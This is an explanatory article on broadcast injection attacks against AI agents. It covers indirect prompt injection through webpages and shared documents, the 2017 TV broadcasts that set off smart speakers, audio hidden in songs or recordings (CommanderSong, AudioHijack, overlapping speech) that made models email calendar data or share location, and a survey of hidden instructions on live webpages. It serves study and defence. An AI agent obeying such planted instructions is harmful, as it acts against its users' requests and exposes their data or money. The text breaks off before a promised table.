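# Broadcast-scale injection attacks on AI agents that read shared media

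## What a broadcast injection is

A broadcast injection is an attack on AI agents through a published item that many of them can read, such as a webpage, sound recording, image or document. An AI agent is a language model that reads material and takes actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The published item contains instructions that its author wants agents to obey. An agent that treats them as commands may do something its user never asked for, and because many agents can read the item, the same thing can happen to many users.

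A broadcast injection is a form of prompt injection, a weakness known since 2022. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in May of that year, and the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop, which Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write out formally. The model begins with a context, meaning all the text on which it bases its next output. At the start this contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request. From these the model picks an action: it either stops or calls a tool with particular inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns a result, say the text of a webpage, and the agent adds the call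 and the result to the end of its context:

new context = old context + action taken + result returned

The model then picks its next action from the longer context, and so on until it stops and reports to the user.

In this basic design nothing filters the result on its way in, and it stays for the rest of the task. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of this persistence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions. In tasks of four tool calls, with no defence, an instruction that arrived with the first result succeeded 61% of the time, against 15% for the second result, 6% for the third and zero for the fourth. Some of this difference may come from how calls are counted, because an agent that obeys an instruction in its last result usually has to make another call, so that result is no longer the last. In three-call tasks the drop from first result to second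 was also much smaller, from 40% to 35%. Still, earlier instructions succeeded more often, as one would expect if every new decision gives the agent another chance to obey an old instruction.

### Why data and commands run together

Developers tag the text in a model's context to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources by authority. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the usual order as the developer first, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, which includes whatever the tools return. The model should therefore use text from a webpage as information and never follow it as an instruction.

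But the model has to learn this ranking, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Tags and text all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from that activity which tag was in place. Since the wording never changed, the classifiers could learn only the trace that a tag leaves. Ye and colleagues then applied them to a short conversation about gardening, on a small open model. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that marked everything as the user's words. So whether a passage registered as reasoning depended on its style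 and hardly at all on its tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Prompt injection can be compared to SQL injection, the database attack it is named after. A careless website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never treats the text as a command. SQL injection has been around for nearly thirty years, peaked around 2010, and is now rare on websites.

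In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that this history will lead engineers who know SQL injection to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. A fix for SQL injection can keep commands and data apart because a database engine handles them differently, but a language model processes all of its input the same way, to predict the next token. For example, when a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a sentence hidden in one CV can become part of the recruiter's instructions. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair the older flaw, but he doubts they can ever fully repair this one, and advises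 them to limit what a confused model can do.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that delimiters, role labels and written warnings create no hard security boundary, but it treats creating a real one as a research problem. One possible approach is to use blocks of input that the model can read but cannot execute. David C's pessimism would need revising if someone built such a boundary, but nobody has yet shown a general-purpose model that has one.

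### The outside party

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the form of the attack relevant here. In this attack, someone with no authority to direct an agent places instructions in material the agent reads, such as search results, emails or files. Until then, most people thought of prompt injection as a user typing tricks into a chatbot. Indirect injection involves three parties: a user who makes an ordinary request, an agent that fetches material, and an outside source that wrote the material. The attacker never needs access to the user's account or to the agent.

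Their tests were laboratory demonstrations. They built a mock assistant with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and memory. Every tool returned content they had prepared, so the assistant touched no real website or mailbox. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, with instructions planted in pages stored on their own machines. Planted text led the models to push a fake prize on the user, fetch new instructions from a mock server, and email the planted text to other people. The findings are qualitative and show that these attacks can work, but not how often. Instructions planted in software code also influenced a code-completion tool, but much less when the code was part of a larger program.

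The definition depends on authority because wording alone can't show whether a text is an injection. A software project's setup page is full of instructions, and an agent asked to install the software should follow them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a plain statement of fact can be an injection. In one of its test cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item using the platform's order record, which allows a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the figure at $1,074.99. This is an injection because the user wanted the decision based on the order record, and the buyer has no authority to change that. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be an ordinary lie. Across five models with no defence, planted text that openly set the agent a goal succeeded in 15.0% of runs, while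 text that misstated the rules for the decision succeeded in 21.2%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, conclude that even perfectly separating data from commands would not be enough. Their argument, which they call informal, is that an attacker can always describe circumstances in which the harmful action would be the right one, so any fixed rule either lets some attacks through or blocks some honest requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignores such claims will turn down genuine approvals, and one that accepts them will pay out on forged ones. The argument depends mostly on the agent being unable to check the claim. If the agent can look up the approval in a record the attacker cannot write to, much of the dilemma goes away, but plenty of what agents read on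 the open web can't be checked against such a record.

### One artifact, many readers

A broadcast injection is an indirect prompt injection in one published item that many agents can read. The item is the artifact, and the number of agents that take it in is its reach. The attacker doesn't need to know which agents will read it. Greshake and colleagues had already listed untargeted attacks, aimed at "masses of people", as well as attacks on chosen individuals. The delivery methods they listed included text left in public places for a search to pick up, as well as emails sent to a victim. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that an attacker has to tamper with a shared page or document only once, and every later agent that opens it may set off the attack again.

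A broadcast injection doesn't require the attacker to pick a recipient, unlike a message aimed at one person, such as the single crafted email that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through the EchoLeak flaw. Unlike poisoned training data, it leaves the model unchanged and can affect only agents that open the artifact.

Many of the things an agent reads are shared in this way. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary webpages among the places where a browser agent may meet untrusted instructions. Emails and invites are normally addressed to particular people, while forum threads and webpages can be read by anyone who visits them. An early example in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is a Wikipedia article that someone edits to include instructions for visiting agents. Parker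 (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, reports that the Google Chrome team's automated attack tests give priority to "broad-reach vectors", by which he means social media posts and advertisements.

An injection can influence an agent that has personal information about its user even if the attacker knows nothing about that user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a seller controlled only the content attached to its own product and knew nothing about the customer. The seller planted generic directions, which could be constructed the same way for every customer, and the agent, which did know the customer, supplied the personal reasons for buying. With GPT-5 as the agent and six models playing customers, acceptance of the seller's product rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in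 three simulated environments, compared with neutral content. No real person took part, and the product always met the customer's basic requirements, so the figures do not predict what shoppers would do.

Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who does not know the user's task cannot ensure that a given run reaches the decision the attack targets. They therefore pair each attack with a task that does reach it, and measure success from there. Other benchmarks that put the planted text in the agent's path also don't test whether a run would reach that point on its own, though a published artifact depends on this every time.

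### Five conditions for harm

For an artifact to do harm through a particular agent, the agent must read it, the instruction in it must survive conversion into the model's input, the model must follow that instruction, the agent must have permission to carry it out, and nothing must stop the action. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy one plain T-shirt, and a seller has added a line to its product description meant to get AI agents to put a pair of socks in the basket as well. The seller's right to write its own description doesn't entitle it to decide what this customer buys.

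The agent first has to open the page. It may search, get thirty listings and open only four, and if the seller's is not among them, the agent never reads the injected text. The seller has little control over this beyond what any shop does to attract visitors.

Next, software turns the page into something the model can take in. This page representation may be plain text, the underlying HTML code or a rendered snapshot, and each keeps some things and loses others. A line in the main description will probably come through. A line inside an advertisement might not: in the design Parker describes, Chrome withholds embedded frames from sites unrelated to the task, so the model would never receive it. (The first version that Chrome put into use was simpler than this.)

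The compliance rate is the share of trials in which a model acts on the line after receiving it. A model that doesn't comply may not have noticed the line. Zhang and colleagues used another model to label how two undefended agents responded to planted content. GLM-5 followed it in 12.9% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12.0%. But GLM-5 openly resisted in only 25.1%, against 44.3% for Sonnet, and most of the remaining runs showed no visible reaction. In the T-shirt case, an agent that didn't react would buy the shirt without mentioning the odd line in the description.

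If the model follows the injected line, the result depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only compare prices cannot add socks to a basket, so the seller gains nothing. An agent that can fill a basket but cannot pay may cause a nuisance. The seller makes a sale only if the agent has a saved card or the user pays at the end. OpenAI describes the same requirement by saying that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting).

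The checks come last. In Chrome, a second model judges whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the raw page, and it might well reject socks when the user asked for a shirt. If it approves the socks, the agent is supposed to pause before payment and ask the user to confirm or finish the purchase. The user can still remove the socks at that point, but will pay for them if they click through without looking at the basket. Automatic checks have particular difficulty with actions that resemble the task. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that vet tool calls and found that they blocked between 0% and 9.7% of the harmful calls the models made. The defences missed the rest mostly because those calls used tools the job required anyway.

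Studies seldom cover all five conditions. For instance, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) finds instructions on live webpages and tests whether they change a model's summary of the page. Its count of these instructions is a lower bound, and it does not test whether an agent would act on them. Finding an instruction on the live web therefore does not show that any agent obeyed it or that anyone lost money.

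With many readers, the conditions are also no longer independent of one another. Agents that open the seller's page get the same description, and those built on the same model are likely to respond to it in similar ways. Their permissions vary far more from user to user. One agent might be logged in with a saved card and a user who approves everything, while another is logged out and cannot buy anything. Exposure, the number of agents an artifact could cause to act harmfully, therefore depends on permissions as well as on reach and compliance.

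## Audio that reaches many voice assistants at once

In 2017, three television broadcasts in the United States set off voice assistants in viewers' homes. The assistants ran on smart speakers, mostly Google Home and Amazon's Echo. They matched speech to a limited set of commands and had no language model choosing the next step, so they weren't AI agents in the sense used here, but they could already set alarms and start purchases. A smart speaker listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", the name of the Echo's assistant, and treats whatever comes next as a request. In early 2017 the assistants were bad at telling who was speaking, so a voice from the television was often enough to trigger them.

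### Three broadcasts in 2017

The first case started in Dallas, where a six-year-old reportedly asked her family's Echo to play dollhouse with her and get her a dollhouse. The family received a dollhouse costing about $160 and four pounds of cookies. Jim Patton, an anchor on the San Diego station CW6, then made a fond remark about the girl on a morning show that included the wake word and the order. Viewers complained that their own Echos had responded.

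Accounts differ on whether those Echos placed orders. According to Hackett's *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (2017), the station said that a number of them had. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) reported only that they had tried to. In The Verge's *Amazon's Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017), Patton said that the station had heard of a handful of attempts, but that he did not know how many people were affected and didn't think any purchase had gone through.

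The fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none. Amazon told the site that buying by voice takes two steps, a request for a product and then a spoken "yes". Snopes tried two Alexa devices and could not get either to buy anything without that confirmation. It ran these tests about a month after the broadcast, so we can't be sure from them what every Echo did that morning. Most likely, the remark activated some Echos, a few of them began an order, and the orders stopped when nobody said yes. Amazon had switched voice purchasing on by default, as Hackett points out, so the devices had permission to buy, and the confirmation step probably prevented the harm.

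The Burger King case in April was deliberate. In a 15-second advert, an employee addressed Google's assistant by its wake phrase and asked about the Whopper burger, and Google Home speakers and some Android phones answered by reading from Wikipedia. Google made its devices ignore the advert within hours, according to AdExchanger's *Could Burger King's Stunt Lead To Stricter Protocol Around Voice Activated Ads?*, but an altered version set them off again that same night, during two late-night talk shows. Burger King confirmed the block and the new version to the BBC. So a block aimed at one known recording lasted less than a day against an advertiser who was willing to make another. (Amazon's method of recognising known broadcasts by an audio fingerprint belongs with the defences at the source, covered later.)

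The advert also depended on a second shared source, Wikipedia, which supplied the answer to Burger King's question and which anyone can edit. The BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia* reports that members of the public edited the entry to call the Whopper the "worst hamburger product" and to add cyanide to its ingredients. People who had bought no airtime could therefore change what strangers' speakers read out. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, concluded that nothing in the law seemed to stop another company from doing what Burger King did. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, declined to comment on the advert and had earlier turned down a privacy group's request to investigate always-on devices.

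In September 2017, characters in the season 21 premiere of the cartoon *South Park* gave orders to home assistants throughout the episode. *Amazon Echo Owners Were Pranked by South Park* (Pullen, 2017) reports that viewers ended up with reminders, alarms and new items on their shopping lists. Digital Trends collected posts and videos from people whose Echos had responded, including one viewer left with a 7am alarm and an obscene shopping-list entry. These effects are better documented than the dollhouse orders, which makes sense because an Echo could add an item to a list without asking anyone to confirm it.

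These reports show that one broadcast can make assistants in many homes act at once, though none gives a count of the devices involved. The effects in these cases ranged from annoying to funny, and the reports don't establish that anyone lost money.

### Commands that listeners do not recognise

All three broadcasts used plain speech, so viewers could hear what had happened and undo it. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) had already shown that an attacker could instead use sounds that people could not understand but that devices interpreted as commands. They produced such sounds both when they knew how the speech recogniser worked internally and when they could only feed it sounds and observe the results. According to an Engineering.com article, *Subliminal Messages*, noise in a YouTube video or from a loudspeaker could mask the commands, which could make a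 phone switch to airplane mode or open a website.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) note that the version of this early work without inside knowledge of the recogniser took a lot of human labour, and that the version with it targeted a kind of acoustic model that most modern recognisers had abandoned for deep neural networks. Ultrasonic attacks, which send commands at pitches above human hearing, are poorly suited to broadcasting because the attacker has to put special equipment close to the device.

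Yuan and colleagues hid voice commands in songs so that the commands could spread over the internet or by radio. They used 12 commands, including ones to open a front door and make a credit card payment, and 26 songs from four genres to make more than 200 altered recordings. Their target was Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser whose code and models they could study in full. When they fed the files directly into Kaldi, it decoded every word of all 12 commands.

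Playing the songs aloud was harder. The team knew of no commercial voice device that ran on Kaldi, so as a stand-in they recorded the songs on an iPhone in a meeting room, 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker, and used Kaldi to transcribe the recordings. Two commands played through three different speakers gave success rates between 60% and 96%. These rates may not be the share of plays that worked, because in their file tests Yuan and colleagues define success as the share of the command's words that the recogniser gets right. If the room tests use the same definition, a score of 60% could mean that Kaldi correctly transcribed six words in ten of a phone-call command, and an assistant might not act on that.

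The versions made for playing aloud also needed much larger changes to the song. In the file versions, the added signal had at most about 4% of the original song's power. In the versions for playing aloud, it had roughly 70%, based on the signal-to-noise figures that Yuan and colleagues report.

Yuan and colleagues recruited 204 people through an online marketplace and asked them whether they heard anything abnormal. For the file versions, the share who said yes ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock. For the room versions it averaged 65%, and many of these listeners blamed the speaker or thought it sounded like radio noise. Nobody identified a single word of any command, even after repeated listening. There is some reason to doubt how closely people listened, because the 26 clips of about 20 seconds each add up to almost nine minutes, and Yuan and colleagues say the whole survey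 took five or six. Still, it is fairly clear that most people who heard the room versions noticed something wrong but could not tell what it was.

A broadcaster can't choose which recogniser each listener's device runs, so an attack's reach depends heavily on whether a recording made for one recogniser also works on others. Yuan and colleagues got mixed results when they tested this. They tried three commands on products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech-recognition company, without access to its models. Its online transcription service, which received the files directly, scored 100% on two commands and 66% on the third. Its voice-typing app, which heard the songs from a loudspeaker, scored 100% on the same two and zero on the third. DeepSpeech, another open-source recogniser, decoded none of the songs the team gave it. After altering ten songs a second time, the team got them to work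 on both Kaldi and DeepSpeech, but only when the recognisers received the files directly.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) described the same limitation across the field. They wrote that hidden commands often depended on detailed knowledge of one model and on particular microphones and speakers, and they set out to remove those dependencies.

Two small tests in the CommanderSong study come closest to an actual broadcast. In one, the team turned an altered clip into a YouTube video and played it through a desktop speaker to a phone up to half a metre away. In the other, they used a software-controlled transmitter to simulate an FM station, and an ordinary radio played the song near three models of phone. The phones recognised the command each time. The command was to open a door, but no door was connected. In both tests the phone was already running a voice-typing app, which only displayed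 the command as text.

Yuan and colleagues also tried two simple defences that change the incoming sound and check whether the transcript changes too. Adding noise exposed the file versions but not the room versions, which were built to withstand noise. Lowering the sampling rate to 70% of the original worked on both. The attack's success rate fell to zero for the files and 8% for the room versions, while the recogniser's success rate on legitimate audio was still 91%. They call these experiments preliminary and did not test an attacker who prepared for the defence.

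### From transcripts to actions

Kaldi and iFLYTEK's typing app only turn sound into text. In early voice assistants built on language models, one program transcribed the speech, a language model read the transcript, and a third program spoke the answer. A single audio-language model does this work directly from sound, without a transcript. It responds faster and can use information that a transcript leaves out, such as music or background noise.

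A user might speak a request ("what is this meeting about?") and also supply a recording for the model to analyse. The model receives both through the same audio channel, so it can confuse the recording with the request, just as a text-based agent can confuse a webpage with its user's message.

Some audio-language models can now use tools. In 2018, a hidden command could make a speech recogniser produce a wrong transcript, which mattered only if another program acted on it. A model with tools can act on the command directly by searching the web, downloading a file or sending an email. The attacker also doesn't have to impersonate the device's owner or wait for a wake word, because the user has already asked the model to listen.

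### AudioHijack

In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues published the most thorough test of this danger, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They built AudioHijack, a system that alters an ordinary recording so that a model processing it will do something the attacker chose in advance. The attacker controls only the recording and does not know what the user will ask. According to the researchers, only one earlier study had looked at this kind of injection through sound, with a few trial cases on two models. That study also tested altered images, which are covered in their own section below.

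Chen and colleagues attacked 13 models, all fairly small, and tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, taking on a strange persona, and misusing a tool. They tested each recording on 100 user requests that had not been used to prepare it, which matters for broadcasting because one recording has to work on many users with different requests. Average success across the six kinds ranged from 79% to 96%. Recordings prepared for a single request did much worse on new ones, succeeding 18% to 65% of the time on the model where the team compared the two approaches.

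Some models were harder to attack than others. Attacks on SpeechGPT, which represents sound with only about 1,000 distinct tokens, succeeded 15% to 42% of the time, and Chen and colleagues think this coarse encoding limited the attack. Only three of the 13 models could use tools, and their hardest task was to read the user's calendar and then email its contents to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but in 59% on Voxtral Mini, mainly because Voxtral Mini often prompted the user to confirm before it sent the email. A confirmation step seems to have protected the Echo owners in San Diego too, but Amazon had built that step into the shopping process, while Voxtral Mini prompted for confirmation only some of the time.

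The attack worked less often in longer recordings. In one experiment, the team altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to try to make Gemma 3n, a small Google model, claim that it could hear nothing. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one, but rose back to 89% when they altered 30 seconds instead. They did not test clips longer than ten minutes, which is short for a podcast or a meeting.

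To prepare a recording, an attacker using AudioHijack needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. This requirement limits the attack more than any of the above. But many developers publish their models' weights, and some companies sell access to models whose weights, or a close relative's weights, are public. Chen and colleagues used such models to attack three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. They prepared recordings on their own computers and sent them to the companies' services. The averages below cover the six kinds of misbehaviour.

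| Commercial agent | Model used to prepare the recordings | Average success | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, Phi-4-Multimodal | Downloadable version of the same model | 75% | 58% |
| Mistral AI, Voxtral Mini | Downloadable version of the same model | 72% | 65% |
| Mistral AI, Voxtral Small | Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model | 45% | 41% |

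These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success because the team sent only recordings that had already worked on the local model, 50 for each kind of misbehaviour. The table gives the share of those that also worked on the commercial service. The researchers defined the tools themselves, used placeholder addresses, and involved no customers of either company. The Voxtral Small row is the most informative for a broadcast. That model comes from the same company as the model the attacker had and shares a major component with it, but success still dropped by more than a third. Phishing links, which the model has to reproduce exactly, worked only 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between unrelated families of models is still inadequate.

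They also describe the altered sound as imperceptible, but they base this on computed measures of sound quality. The study had no human listeners, so it has no listener data to compare with the CommanderSong survey.

### Defences against altered recordings

There were no defences made for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from text and speech recognition. Most did badly.

The researchers first tried warning the model. A prompt that explained the attack and gave examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, but by more for refusals and phishing links. Next they had the model check whether its own answer matched what the user had asked for. This check wrongly flagged few clean recordings (about 4%), but it caught only 28% of the attacks. It almost never caught the model falsely claiming to hear nothing or refusing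 to help, because either reply can look like an honest failure.

Two other methods measured how much the model's predictions changed when the incoming sound was altered or partly hidden from the model. Hiding part of the sound worked moderately well, but at the setting where it missed attacks and flagged clean recordings equally often, both error rates were between 21% and 36%. Those rates are too high for a service that handles thousands of recordings a day. Detection using filtering, resampling and similar distortions was barely better than guessing.

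The best results came from examining the model's internal activity. A language model gives different weight, or attention, to different parts of its input as it writes each word, and an altered recording drew an unusual amount of attention away from the user's request. A simple classifier trained on this pattern caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. Chen and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The defence is still useful, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model through an online interface usually doesn't have.

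### Speech played over the user's own voice

In AudioHijack, the attacker sends audio files. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) returns to commands played aloud in the room. The attacker plays a command near a phone while its owner is talking to an agent. This attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, and the command has to compete with the owner's voice.

Liu and colleagues mixed spoken commands with ordinary requests using ten methods. Some made the command inaudible, some distorted it, and some left it audible but hard for the user to follow. They gave the mixtures to 11 agents with simulated tools, and a judge model helped to decide whose instruction each agent had followed. On average, the agents followed the attacker's instruction 49% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least at 27%. But Flash-Lite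 carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so some of its resistance probably came from processing audio or following instructions poorly. Liu and colleagues suggest that better perception also makes a model more sensitive to some hidden commands.

The 49% average is too high for a broadcast because it includes two inaudible methods that need special equipment near the phone. One of them, an ultrasonic method, had the highest average at 82%, and the other also scored well. The other eight methods average 43%. Users also had another reason to notice the attack, which usually made their own request fail. Agents completed 76% of those requests normally and 25% under attack. Someone who asks for the weather and doesn't get it may well look at the screen.

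Those results come from audio that the researchers mixed on a computer, but they also played sound through the air. At half a metre, success averaged 69% when the source faced the phone and 28% when it was at a right angle. A longer-range test played audible commands in a foreign language to three unnamed models at four distances from two to five metres. The attack worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance, but Liu and colleagues treat these as individual cases, not as rates.

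The researchers then tested the Doubao AI Smartphone, which has an agent that can operate apps. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory asked it to check the weather and plan a route while commands played nearby. The inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers often noticed the distorted commands. When the commands used dialects and similar speech, volunteers tended to hear a voice without understanding the command. In a separate demonstration, the phone turned on live location sharing and texted the link to the attacker's phone. Neither CommanderSong nor AudioHijack had made a device on sale to the public take a harmful action like this, but the attack required special equipment close to the phone and remains a laboratory demonstration.

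Liu and colleagues built a defence that separates the voices in a recording and blocks the request if the second voice belongs to a different speaker and seems to be saying something meaningful. Averaged over the ten attack methods, it cut the attacker's success rate from 49% to 14%. Warnings in the prompt helped less on the model where the team compared them. The defence also raises false alarms where several people are talking. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of clean requests in recordings of traffic, a bus, a station and a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. A living room with the television on would be an obvious place to test it next, since the second voice there comes from the broadcast and is nearly always harmless.

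The study has other limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers few devices and rooms, the volunteers were a small group from one laboratory, and smart speakers still need testing.

### Sound in a room and sound in a file

The risk these attacks pose in a real broadcast depends on whether the sound travels through a room or reaches the model as a file.

The 2017 incidents are still the best evidence that one broadcast can set off many devices through the air, and they involved audible speech. There is much less evidence for hidden commands. The altered songs worked at 1.5 metres or less, on one recogniser and some of another company's products. The overlapping commands of 2026 worked while a user was already talking to an agent, and a broadcaster cannot know when that is happening in each home. The broadcast would have to wake the device first or rely on the few viewers who happened to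 be mid-conversation. Every home also has a different speaker, microphone and layout, and in laboratory tests success fell with angle and varied between loudspeakers. A hidden command on television might work in some homes, but no measurements so far support an estimate of how many, and the laboratory percentages would be a bad guide.

Audio delivered as a file avoids most of these obstacles. If someone posts a podcast episode containing an injection and thousands of people ask their agents to summarise it, each agent receives the recording directly, so the attack doesn't depend on a wake word, room acoustics or timing. Chen and colleagues note that some agents already fetch audio and video from webpages by themselves, so a person may never play the recording, and it matters much less whether the altered sound is noticeable. This is a broadcast injection in the full sense, and AudioHijack's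 79–96% figure applies only to this route.

Even so, the share of those thousands of agents that would misbehave is likely to be far lower. The attacker needs the weights of the model each agent uses, or of a closely related model, and the audience will use a mixture of models. Many agents will transcribe the episode first, which removes the direct path from sound to model that AudioHijack exploits, although a plainly spoken instruction could survive as text. The episode may run for an hour, well past the ten minutes tested. Chen and colleagues did not examine complete platforms or devices, so it's unknown how well an altered recording survives the compression that audio and video sites apply to uploads. The danger looks greatest where many products share one model with published weights and can send emails or download files without the user's approval.

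So far this is a laboratory result. None of these studies reports finding an altered recording on a live platform or a person harmed by one, and none tracked a single published recording across several unrelated agents. Such an experiment would provide better evidence about broadcast attacks than another high success rate on a model whose weights the attacker already has.

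## Webpages that carry instructions for AI agents

Thousands of live webpages already carry instructions for AI agents, while altered recordings have so far appeared only in laboratories. Most of these instructions seem to come from site owners who are joking or want AI systems to leave their work alone. A small share are attempts to get money or data.

### What a person sees and what a model receives

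When someone opens a webpage, the server sends a response in two parts. The headers come first and give the browser technical details, such as the file type. The body follows, usually in HTML, and holds the page's text and the code for laying it out. The browser doesn't display the headers, comments in the code, the metadata used for link previews, or structured data (a machine-readable summary that might give a search engine a product's price). Other text is part of the page but hidden by its styling, usually for harmless reasons. For example, the text in a closed menu is hidden until someone clicks on it.

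Software can get different content from a webpage than a person does, and what a model gets depends on how the page is represented. Four representations are common. Plain text keeps the words and drops the code, while HTML keeps both. The raw response includes the HTTP headers as well as the HTML. A snapshot describes the page after a browser has drawn it, including which parts a visitor could see or click.

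The form of an instruction affects whether it reaches the model and whether the model can detect that it was hidden. An instruction in an HTTP header reaches the model only if the model receives the raw response, and one in a comment is usually lost when software strips the page to plain text. A hidden paragraph may survive in plain text, where it looks like any other paragraph. In HTML, the styling that hides it is still there, which indicates that no person was meant to read it.

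A server can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people, so someone who checks the page in a browser might never see what an agent received. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a report for the agent-security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) examined responses in Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages collected by an automated crawler. On 139 sites, a header recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified it as one. This doesn't show that the sites changed their content for bots, but a site has to classify its visitors before it can do so.

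### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The largest study of live injections is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues published in April 2026. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines directly and can find servers that no other page links to.

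The search produced 31,206 matches, but about half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles that quote injections to explain them. After review, the team confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They treat this as a lower bound because a phrase search misses injections with unusual wording and those in most languages other than English.

Injections of this kind are rare. In Common Crawl, the team confirmed them on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that these rates can't include Censys and Shodan, because the team collected only results from them that already matched a phrase. Those two services supplied about a fifth of the instances but more than 85% of the hosts.

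The wording is very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances into 363 templates, and 54 of them account for 95% of instances, which matters for the signature-based filters covered later. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, or about half. An unusual header appeared on 1,017 hosts, probably nearly all the same ones, perhaps because they share an operator or a copied configuration. The team found no evidence of coordination, but the 2,042 hosts may reflect far fewer separate decisions.

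By their count, about 87% of the instances were invisible to people. The most certain part of that figure is the 70% in headers, comments, metadata and structured data, which browsers don't display. To classify the rest, the team loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026 and used a fairly broad definition of hidden text. It included text with less contrast against the background than accessibility guidelines recommend, although many people can read such text. It also included text outside the visible part of the window, which may include footers that a visitor could scroll down to. Only 236 instances, under 2%, were classified as visible. The remaining 11% had disappeared or were on pages that didn't load.

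About 80% of the instances were in the site operator's own content. Another 20% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job adverts, and 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. An attacker who wanted reach would do better to post on someone else's busy page than on a quiet one of their own, but there is little sign of that here. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on those ranked between 100,000 and a million, although job and shopping sites had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking. However, Common Crawl contains very little social media, where an attacker might find it easiest to post.

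Many of these injections had been online for a long time. The team looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive:

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Share of copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

These figures give the ages of the surviving injections and omit any that disappeared before October 2025, so they don't show how long a typical injection lasts. When the team loaded pages in January 2026, however, 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. An attacker still may not need a page to last if many agents read it in its first week.

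### Why site owners write to agents

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by apparent aim. One instance can have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

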